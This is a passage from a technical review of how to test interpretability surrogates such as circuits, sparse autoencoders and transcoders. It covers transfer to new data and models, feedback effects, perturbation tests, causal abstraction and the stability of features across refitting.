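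New inputs can also show that an apparent difference doesn't matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and used different connections. This is weak evidence that the models copy rare tokens by a separate mechanism, because connections found in only one band also helped in the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

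A null result like this needs evidence that the test could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and checked that their method detected this difference. They didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so their conclusion doesn't extend to those.

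They also found that a circuit's score depends heavily on which connections the tester leaves active. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only those the search selected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that passes such a test on new inputs may owe its success to connections that aren't part of the explanation. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that circuits often fail to transfer to other kinds of data at all.

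### Moving an SAE to new text or a new model

For SAEs, the simplest check is to measure the error again on the new text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages and tried it on other material. They then froze it and trained a second SAE, with 1,024 features, on whatever the first one missed in each domain. Their figures for explained variance correspond to these FVUs:

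| Text | Original SAE | With 1,024 extra features |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.28 | – |
| UN debates | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Chemistry | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Russian | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The SAE missed nearly twice as much of the variance in Russian as in the text it was trained on. Adding about five active features per token closed the gap without changing the old features, so the problem seems to have been missing features. A new language doesn't always cause such a gap. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 missed 34% of the variance in Russian and 33% in the educational pages.

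The model can also change, as when developers train a base model further to make a chat model. Researchers would like to avoid training a new SAE each time. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B left 39% of the variance unexplained on the chat version, compared with 31% for an SAE trained on the chat version. The two SAEs raised the cross-entropy loss by similar amounts, 0.10 and 0.08 respectively.

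Those figures exclude the roughly 0.2% of tokens with unusually large activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. Including them raised the base SAE's mean squared error from 1,327 to more than 724,000. Fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens reduced the error to 1,189, whereas training an SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens. That so little fine-tuning was enough suggests that most features were sound and the SAE was badly calibrated for extreme values, but it doesn't prove this, because fine-tuning could have changed any of the features.

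Both SAEs did worse on answers that the chat model had written. The base SAE raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.49, and the chat SAE raised it to 0.46. Kissane and colleagues reasonably conclude that the base SAE transfers well compared with the chat SAE. But both roughly tripled the loss, even though the standard score, "loss recovered", was above 97% for each. The change of text probably contributed more than the switch of models, since both SAEs were trained on the same general collection of documents. The test used only about 50 instructions.

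Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also finds that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning. Training an SAE on chats does not make it reliable on other text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an SAE trained on chats raised the loss on general text by 0.62, compared with 0.28 for one trained on general text.

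These shifts matter because researchers often use SAEs outside their fitting distribution. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o's base model using pretraining documents, then applied it to conversations with later versions. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models' SAEs on those models' own responses. Most of the published evaluations of Gemma Scope 2 still use text like the pretraining data, so anyone making a claim about conversations should measure the error on conversations.

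Another common test is to train a classifier on the SAE's features and try it on new data. The results are mixed. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) found that such classifiers did worse on eight unfamiliar datasets than classifiers trained on the raw activations. Replacing 30% of the tokens with "..." during SAE training, to break up words that usually occur together, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features generalised better than the original features in image models.

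A failed classifier also doesn't always mean a failed SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Good ones existed across several datasets, but the usual way of selecting features didn't find them.

### When errors return as inputs

The new inputs in these tests came from outside the model, but a replacement model also produces new inputs for itself as its transcoders' errors compound. If it writes text, each token it chooses becomes part of its next input. A surrogate that picks a different token 1% of the time would reproduce a 100-token answer exactly only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), even if one mistake didn't make the next more likely.

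Control engineers know that feedback of this kind can reverse a judgement about which systems are similar. Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray illustrate this in their textbook with three systems:

$$P_1 = \frac{100}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{100}{s-1}.$$

If each system receives a constant input of 1, the output of $P_1$ rises smoothly to 100. The output of $P_2$ is almost the same, with two short extra delays. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a worked version of the example, points out that $P_1$ and $P_2$ would be hard to distinguish from slightly noisy measurements. The output of $P_3$ grows without limit.

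Now add unit feedback, which means subtracting each system's output from the command and using the difference as its input. This turns a response $P$ into $P/(1+P)$. $P_1$ becomes $100/(s+101)$, which settles almost at once near 0.99. $P_3$ becomes $100/(s+99)$, which settles near 1.01. For $P_2$ the denominator becomes

$$0.000625s^3 + 0.050625s^2 + 1.05s + 101.$$

A system with such a cubic denominator is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here the middle product is about 0.053 and the outer product is about 0.063, so the output swings more and more widely.

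Under feedback, $P_1$ and $P_2$ behave very differently even though they looked alike in isolation, while $P_1$ and $P_3$ nearly agree despite having looked different. Engineers therefore use the *gap metric*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is small when two systems behave alike under feedback. It is 0.89 for $P_1$ and $P_2$, but only 0.02 for $P_1$ and $P_3$. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) uses the same examples to explain why comparing systems in isolation isn't enough.

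The strength of the feedback matters too. If only a fifth of the output returns, $P_2$ is stable. Similarly, the effect of a transcoder's error depends on whether later layers amplify or damp it, and a test on the original's own activations can't show which they do. Running the whole replacement model without corrections tests this directly.

Some recent surrogates do fairly well on this test. Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs they studied in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders and ran it on 512 prompts. In the examples they show, the composition and style survived, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. The generator refines each image in only four steps, so errors had few chances to build up. They conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, but similar images are evidence only about outputs.

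*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) sets a harder test, using transcoders that imitate what reasoning training changed in a model's MLPs. The resulting models wrote coherent answers to mathematics and science problems, about as long as the target model's, and recovered much of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. This is good evidence that the errors don't build up uncontrollably over a long answer. But models with similar accuracy can solve different problems. If two models each solve 60% of the problems, the ones they both solve may be only 20% of the total.

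### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a researcher defines divergence in advance, for example as a KL divergence above 1, then tests a surrogate on $n$ randomly chosen inputs and finds none. If the true rate of divergence is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. For 30,000 prompts, that is about one in 10,000.

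The test inputs must be independent, and researchers must not have used them to choose or tune the surrogate. A million tokens from 1,000 documents don't count as a million independent inputs, because a surrogate that diverges on one token tends to diverge on others in the same document. If we count a document as divergent when the surrogate diverges on any of its tokens, the bound is 0.3% of documents.

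The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the inputs. It can be extended if no input is more than $w$ times as likely under the new distribution $Q$ as under the tested distribution $P$. Adding up the probabilities of the inputs on which the models diverge gives

$$\sum_{x\ \text{divergent}} Q(x) \;\le\; w\sum_{x\ \text{divergent}} P(x) \;\le\; \frac{3w}{n}.$$

With $n = 30{,}000$ and $w = 100$, the bound is 1%. With $w = 10{,}000$ it is 100%, which says nothing.

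For text, $w$ grows quickly with length. If each token can be up to 10% more likely than it was in the test, a 100-token prompt can be up to $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as likely. Bounding the divergence rate at 1% would then require a test with no divergences on more than 4 million prompts. If some new prompts could never have appeared in the test, no finite $w$ exists.

Deliberate attacks usually fall under the last case, since an attacker can choose a prompt precisely because nobody would write it by accident. Searching for the worst inputs, as *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* does, is more likely than random sampling to find a failure there. But a search that finds nothing doesn't bound the failure rate, because its inputs aren't a random sample.

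## Perturb both models and compare the effects

A surrogate can match a layer's outputs closely everywhere and still be badly wrong about how the layer responds to a small change. Suppose the layer computes $f(x) = x$ and the surrogate computes

$$g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(10000x).$$

The two values never differ by more than 0.01, and for $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 the FVU is only about 0.00015. But the extra term makes the surrogate's slope vary between $-99$ and 101, while the layer's slope is always 1. If we raise $x$ from 0 to 0.0001, the layer's output rises by 0.0001 and the surrogate's by 0.0085, about 85 times as much.

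Jacobian matching penalises such differences during training, and a perturbation test can detect them afterwards. Whether it does depends on the size of the perturbation. If we raise $x$ from 0 to 1 instead, both outputs rise by 1 to within 0.01, and the test misses the difference.

The layer's exact outputs for every input determine its slopes, so nudging the input helps only because surrogates are approximate and tests are finite. Overwriting a value in the middle of the network gives a new kind of information, because it creates combinations of values that no input produces. The one-step shortcut matched the Boolean network on every input between $-1$ and 1, but overwriting $e$ still distinguished the two.

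### Predict first, then intervene

Suppose that in a surrogate, feature A activates feature B, which makes some token more likely. Before changing the original network, the researcher should write down which later features they expect to weaken when A is switched off, by how much, and which they expect to stay the same. To make the matching change in the original, the researcher subtracts A's contribution (its activation times its writing direction) from the real MLP output and lets the later layers run.

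The test compares how the perturbation changes each model's activations. Let $\delta_o$ be the original's activations at some later layer with the perturbation minus those without it, and let $\delta_s$ be the same difference in the surrogate. The cosine between them measures agreement in direction, and the normalised error $\|\delta_s - \delta_o\|^2 / \|\delta_o\|^2$ also accounts for size. If the original changes by $(1, 0)$ and the surrogate by $(3, 0)$, the cosine is 1 but the error is 4.

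This test works even on the local replacement model, which matches the original by construction until someone perturbs it. The earlier layer $x^2$ and its local model $3x - 2$ agree at $x = 2$, but raising $x$ by 0.1 adds 0.41 to the layer's output and only 0.3 to the local model's.

Control perturbations show whether the effect is specific to A. One control is a random direction of the same length, and another is an unrelated feature that is about equally active. If the control perturbations change the answer as often as removing A does, the result only shows that the network is fragile.

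A striking result is easy to explain afterwards. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final digit of 6 in "36+59", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself. If that explanation were right, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. They warn readers not to read much into such numbers.

Perturbing a CLT feature is more complicated because one feature writes to several layers. In the original model, what appears at layer 2 may help cause what appears at layer 3, so adding the feature's directions at both layers as the network runs could count its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding them fixed during the run. Only the MLPs after that range respond freely to the change.

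### Replacing Texas with California

The best-known test of this kind, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), uses a two-step question. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin. The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

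The first interventions were on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group of features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The features that barely changed are useful evidence because general damage to the model would probably have weakened them too.

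They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find California features that could replace the Texas ones. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

This is good evidence that Haiku's answer depends on something that varies with the state. A memorised sentence about Dallas would not easily explain why the model gave California's capital.

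But the surrogate supplied the directions for the swap, and they may represent more than the concepts they are labeled with. If the CLT had merged "California" and "Sacramento" into one direction because they often occur together, activating it would produce "Sacramento" without any lookup of a capital. Making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city could test this. The answer should become Los Angeles, and if it became Sacramento, the label "California" would be wrong. The swap also doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on the two-step route through Texas, since the network also has the shortcut.

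Some of the reported effects are nearly automatic. With attention patterns fixed, removing feature A lowers the input to feature B by exactly A's direct contribution, whatever the original's MLPs would normally do with A. That contribution is calculated from the surrogate, so a fall in B mostly confirms the surrogate's arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is the effect further along the chain. Lindsey and colleagues likewise give most weight to changes in the model's answer, so the change to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the drop in the Texas features.

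The researchers also had some freedom in how they ran these tests. They chose feature labels and groups before measuring the effects, which is a useful safeguard. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually perturb several features together, try a range of layers and use the layer with the largest effect. Reporting the results for every layer would show how much the measured effect depends on the choice of layer.

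### How well the predictions hold up overall

Case studies can't show how often a graph is right, so Ameisen and colleagues also switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output was also a better predictor of the effect of removing it than its activation or its direct connection to the output.

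A rank correlation of 0.72 means the graphs are fairly good at picking out which features matter, but it doesn't show that they predict the size of the effects accurately. If the predicted effects were 1, 2 and 3 and the real ones were 1, 10 and 100, the rank correlation would be perfect. The test also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and some of the agreement comes from the nearly automatic effects described above.

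In a second test, the researchers perturbed a single token's activations in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the models' full responses. They used three kinds of perturbation: changing an earlier feature, adding a feature's reading direction, and adding a random direction. They consider changing an earlier feature the most realistic. A random direction may fall where activations hardly vary, and the replacement model is most sensitive to the reading directions.

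One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. If the surrogate's predicted change has the right length, a cosine of 0.8 gives an error of $2 - 2(0.8) = 0.4$, so these averages are consistent with the surrogate getting the size about right and the direction wrong by 37 degrees. Rescaling the prediction would barely help, because the lowest possible error at that cosine is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

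The direction of the predicted change became gradually less accurate over later layers, and its size could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local model keeps the normalisation factors fixed, whereas the original model rescales its activations as they change.

Larger CLTs matched the direction of the perturbation effects slightly less well and their size considerably less well, even though they reconstructed the activations better. This is direct evidence that lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more faithful responses. PLTs had similar cosines to CLTs and a lower error after one layer, but the error then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

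The graphs are therefore more trustworthy over a few layers than over many. If an explanation involves a chain across a dozen layers, testing each link in the original network is safer than relying on the surrogate's prediction for the whole chain.

### States the network never visits

An intervention can put the network in a state that no input would produce, and we may learn little from its behaviour there about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$, we get $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each coordinate is an ordinary value on its own. The same can happen with almost any shape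 except a box aligned with the coordinates.

Suppose the network also has a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1.5)$. Inside the disc, $x + y$ never exceeds about 1.41, so the neuron is always off, but at $(1, 1)$ its value is 0.5. If this neuron happens to promote the answer the researcher predicted, the intervention will appear to confirm a mechanism the network never uses.

Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result. Whether a shift matters also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer.

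Strong interventions are a particular concern because they could push the network into unfamiliar states. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Ameisen and colleagues say that they often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero doesn't change the output enough. They suspect that the features capture only part of the real mechanism, in which case the stronger intervention compensates for the missing part. Testing a range of strengths helps, because an effect that grows steadily from small changes is more convincing than one that appears only at a factor of 15.

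*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, tries to flag unnatural states automatically. It records the mean and covariance of a component's normal activations, then flags any patched activation whose distance from the mean exceeds 2, after scaling for how much activations vary in each direction. That threshold makes sense for one or two dimensions, but ordinary activations with 768 dimensions would typically be about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ away. A threshold based on how far new, unperturbed activations lie from the mean would be more reliable.

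The library then labels a flagged activation harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two outputs. But a component that matters would also have a large effect, so this rule can't separate real mechanisms from spurious ones.

Grant and colleagues propose training the intervention to keep activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced departures from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In synthetic tasks, a modified version made interventions work better on unfamiliar cases. They present the method as a first step. The departures that remain may still be harmful.

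### Backup pathways

Removing a part may have no effect because another part takes over, as happened with the three core connections in GPT-2. Removing these connections one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

Backups can also make a correct surrogate look wrong. A surrogate may correctly describe the route a network normally uses but omit a second route that switches on only when the first fails. It will then predict that cutting the first route changes the answer, when the answer actually stays the same. An attribution graph is especially likely to miss the backup because it includes only active features. A researcher who sees no effect should check whether any inactive parts of the network became active after the intervention, then repeat the test with those parts held at their earlier values.

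Inactive features can also matter without any intervention. In Haiku, features for known people suppress features for being unable to answer, and the inactivity of those suppressed features helps explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### The score depends on what replaces the missing part

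To remove part of a network, a researcher has to replace its value with another. Zero is the simplest choice, but it may be an unusual value for that part. Other options are random noise, the part's average value, and its value on a different prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list the replacement value as one of six choices researchers make when testing a circuit. Others include whether to remove whole components or single connections, and whether to do so at every token. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

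These choices can change the result. The usual measure of the original circuit for the John and Mary task is the gap between its raw scores for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's gap. The circuit's discoverers reported 87%. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable methods gave values above 100% or below 0%. Removing connections instead of whole components raised the percentage, while removing them at every token lowered it.

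Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 2 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives 56%, but calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 175%. For some real prompts the percentage was in the tens of thousands, so the average can look good even when the circuit fails on many individual prompts.

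Perturbation methods can disagree about which connections matter without any of them being flawed. Miller and colleagues studied this in tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms. One of these transformers calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero removes this information, so the connection seems essential, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so it seems unnecessary. Three circuit-finding methods had appeared to fail on this model because they replaced values, while the reference circuit used to score them had been defined by setting values to zero. When scored against a reference circuit defined by replacement, all three recovered it perfectly.

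Both answers are right because the two methods measure different things. Zeroing identifies what the network needs to do the task at all, while swapping values between similar prompts identifies what distinguishes those prompts. In the task with John and Mary, the zeroing result includes whatever makes the model produce a name, and the swapping result covers only the choice of name.

In 2026 tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues, leaving extra connections active inflated the scores, which suggests that the problem persists. A claim about a circuit should specify the method used to test it, and it is stronger if it holds under several methods.

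A sparse feature is off most of the time, so zero is a common value for it. But it can be unnatural for the feature to be off when all the features that usually accompany it are on.

### Cutting the link between two layers

Lange and colleagues suggest a test to distinguish a step that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has skipped from one that is spread over several layers. The test cuts the link between the layers, so that the later layer no longer receives the earlier layer's output.

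In their Boolean network, the cut makes the second layer output $\text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ on every input, so the second layer does depend on the first layer's result.

By contrast, suppose two layers each read the raw input and add 0.5 to the same feature. Cutting the link between the layers leaves the total at 1, so we can reasonably treat them as two halves of one step.

Amplification falls in between. If the first layer writes 1 unit of "Copenhagen" and the second reads it and adds another, the cut lowers the total from 2 to 1. The second layer depends on the first but doesn't compute anything new, so Lange and colleagues also compare directions. If the second layer's output depends on the first layer's result and points in a very different direction, the second layer is transforming that result into something else. The difference in direction isn't enough by itself, because the second layer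 may not use the earlier result.

In a language model, removing everything an earlier layer wrote would probably put the next layer in an unnatural state. It is better to remove only the direction in question, or to replace its value with the one from a similar prompt. If the CLT has no feature for that direction, a PLT may have one.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* makes the idea of matching interventions precise. It maps a network's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

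Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One algorithm for this task checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. When both pairs match, replacing the left result with the one from an input whose left pair doesn't match changes the algorithm's answer from "true" to "false". If the network works the same way, transferring the activations that hold its left result should also change its answer to "false". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

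A variable may not be stored in individual neurons, so researchers usually train a map to find the activations that hold it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes too easy to pass if this map can be any invertible function. Under their assumptions, every algorithm that gives the right answers is then an abstraction of every network that gives the same answers.

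The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then match each activation to its input and assign it the intermediate value the algorithm would have. After a swap, the map can output an activation that leads to the required answer, so the network passes without having computed the intermediate value. The theorem also assumes that there are countably many inputs, as with text, and that the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

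The theorem applies only to networks that already solve the task, but the experiments also included networks that don't. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the John and Mary task in Pythia models with *random* weights. Random weights contain no information about names or grammar, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

One response is to restrict the map, usually to a linear one. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own ability. That makes them look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may add something the model lacks. A linear map could also miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear way.

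Another reply is that a map shouldn't generalise if it only memorises its training examples. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe that map as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. This check is useful, but the new examples have to differ in the right way, because maps that failed on new names had done well on new sentences with familiar names.

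This objection applies less to SAEs and transcoders than to a map trained to pass the test, because their directions are fixed before anyone proposes an algorithm and interventions only add or subtract those directions. Still, someone who can choose among millions of features, several layers and any intervention strength has many ways to get the expected answer. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how often it succeeds when there is no learned algorithm to find.

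### Counterfactual tests of competing circuits

Interventions can also help to choose between circuits that fit equally well. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 experiment on a toy network, mixes values from two runs, a clean one that shows the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. It gives each circuit four scores:

- *Sufficiency* is high if the circuit's clean values restore the behaviour in the corrupted run.
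- *Necessity* is high if the circuit's corrupted values destroy the behaviour in the clean run.
- *Completeness* is high if clean values in the rest of the network can't restore the behaviour.
- *Independence* is high if corrupted values in the rest of the network don't destroy it.

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one set of neurons scored highest for completeness and independence. Distinguishing the candidates therefore required testing the rest of the network. A researcher who tests only the proposed circuit could easily miss the difference.

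The winning neurons still didn't determine a unique circuit. Several versions with the same neurons but different connections all got the same scores. We would expect this if the tests replace the values of whole neurons, because every version contains the same ones. Removing individual connections might distinguish some of these versions. The experimenters plan to look at the network's weights instead, since they suspect that activation-based tests may have reached their limit.

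## Refit the surrogate and try the method where the answer is known

The tests so far have compared one surrogate with the original. But training starts from random weights, so a second run might produce a different surrogate with the same error. Refitting with another random seed, width or architecture shows which parts of an explanation come from the data rather than from those choices. It doesn't show whether the method finds a network's real parts, so researchers also need to test the method on a network whose parts they already know.

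### SAEs from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one MLP of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, and counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both led to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

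The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as seeds were added, and was still about 35% with nine SAEs. Some of these features are easy to interpret. One with no counterpart in the second run responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while wider dictionaries and more active features reduced it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This figure isn't comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because they used a smaller dictionary and compared only writing directions. More training reduced the share of unstable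 features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also fire less often, and their automatic descriptions mention word fragments much more often.

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise, though. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE covers the circle with three directions 120 degrees apart. Another run could rotate all three by 60 degrees with the same average error. Each feature's closest match would then have a cosine of 0.5, so all three would count as unstable even though both runs found the same plane.

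Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions among one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features nearly as well as for its own. In a synthetic test, they confined 20 of 100 true features to a single plane. Repeated runs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but recovered those 20 only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause. Still, a claim about a plane or a larger subspace may hold after refitting even when a claim about a particular feature does not.

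### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski refitted transcoders and found that many of the features that come back are copies of the original's neurons. The models they studied use *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron reads two directions and multiplies the results:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. A strongly active neuron responds roughly to one direction, which is $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when $u_i$ is positive and $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when it is negative. Each neuron therefore counts as two units. A transcoder feature is a *neuron feature* if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In most transcoders, these features form a visibly separate cluster, although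 the best threshold varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

The analysis covered 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of all activations, because they fire much more often than the rest. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, they make up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations. Both results come from favourable layers and a lenient threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, neuron features account for between 14% and 59% of activations, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Neuron features are usually rarer in early layers.

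To find out which features the data determine, the researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both directions.

| Dictionary size | Shared features | Neuron features | Both | Activations from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
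| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 30% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 22% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 14% |

In the dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 (2%) reappeared after refitting, including about 91% of the neuron features and about 1% of the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that 22,000 is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately. This may be a coincidence, since slightly fewer than half of the features that reappeared are neuron features.

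JumpReLU transcoders behave differently. At a width of 262,000, they had 67,000 shared features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features were stable without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which is a serious gap because most of the public transcoders they examined use JumpReLU.

### Whether the other features describe the layer

At layer 22, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's is about 0.3. It stays about 0.3 with only the neuron features and falls to about 0.05 with only the others. The neuron features' result is unsurprising, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, and a feature that copies an active neuron reproduces one of those terms. The low value for the other features is more informative, because they could have matched the Jacobian by combining neurons and mostly didn't.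 But a Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes, and the study didn't test larger interventions on the other features as a group.

The other features also kept much of their random starting direction. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the median cosine between a non-neuron feature's reading direction and its random start was 0.48. Two random directions in this 2,560-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Part of what such a feature reads is left over from initialisation, which helps explain why another seed gives a different feature. Training lasted about 490 million tokens, and a longer run might have moved the features further. In the JumpReLU transcoder that the researchers checked, most features that still fired had moved well away from their start.

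If so many useful features are neurons, a researcher might do without the transcoder. As in Gemma 3 4B, sparsified neurons had better KL divergence but worse FVU than transcoders in several other models. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map that follows them partly to reduce KL divergence, which the usual transcoder loss doesn't include. Without the map, the neurons did badly on both measures.

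Transcoders do seem to add some things. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best predicted the pair, then looked at the text on which each fired most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the pair for 76% of the chosen features and practically none of the chosen neurons. The advantage depends on the transcoder, since the figure was only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B.

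In a second example, three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B respond to a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red". One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on colour words in general, and the third on words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A TopK transcoder has features that fire only on "red". A combination of four neurons matches the writing direction of one of these features with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The transcoder may plausibly be separating meanings that the neurons mix, but Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary and aren't sure how far the original network represents such features.

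Their study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B also gives a reason not to dismiss features that fail to match a neuron. They found 87 transcoder features that write to the part of the residual stream used for addition. Removing all 87 cut accuracy from 94% to 31%. Removing the 63 that closely match neurons cut it to 75%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. But once the 63 are gone, removing the 24 as well lowers accuracy from 75% to 31%, so the 24 look more like a backup than artefacts.

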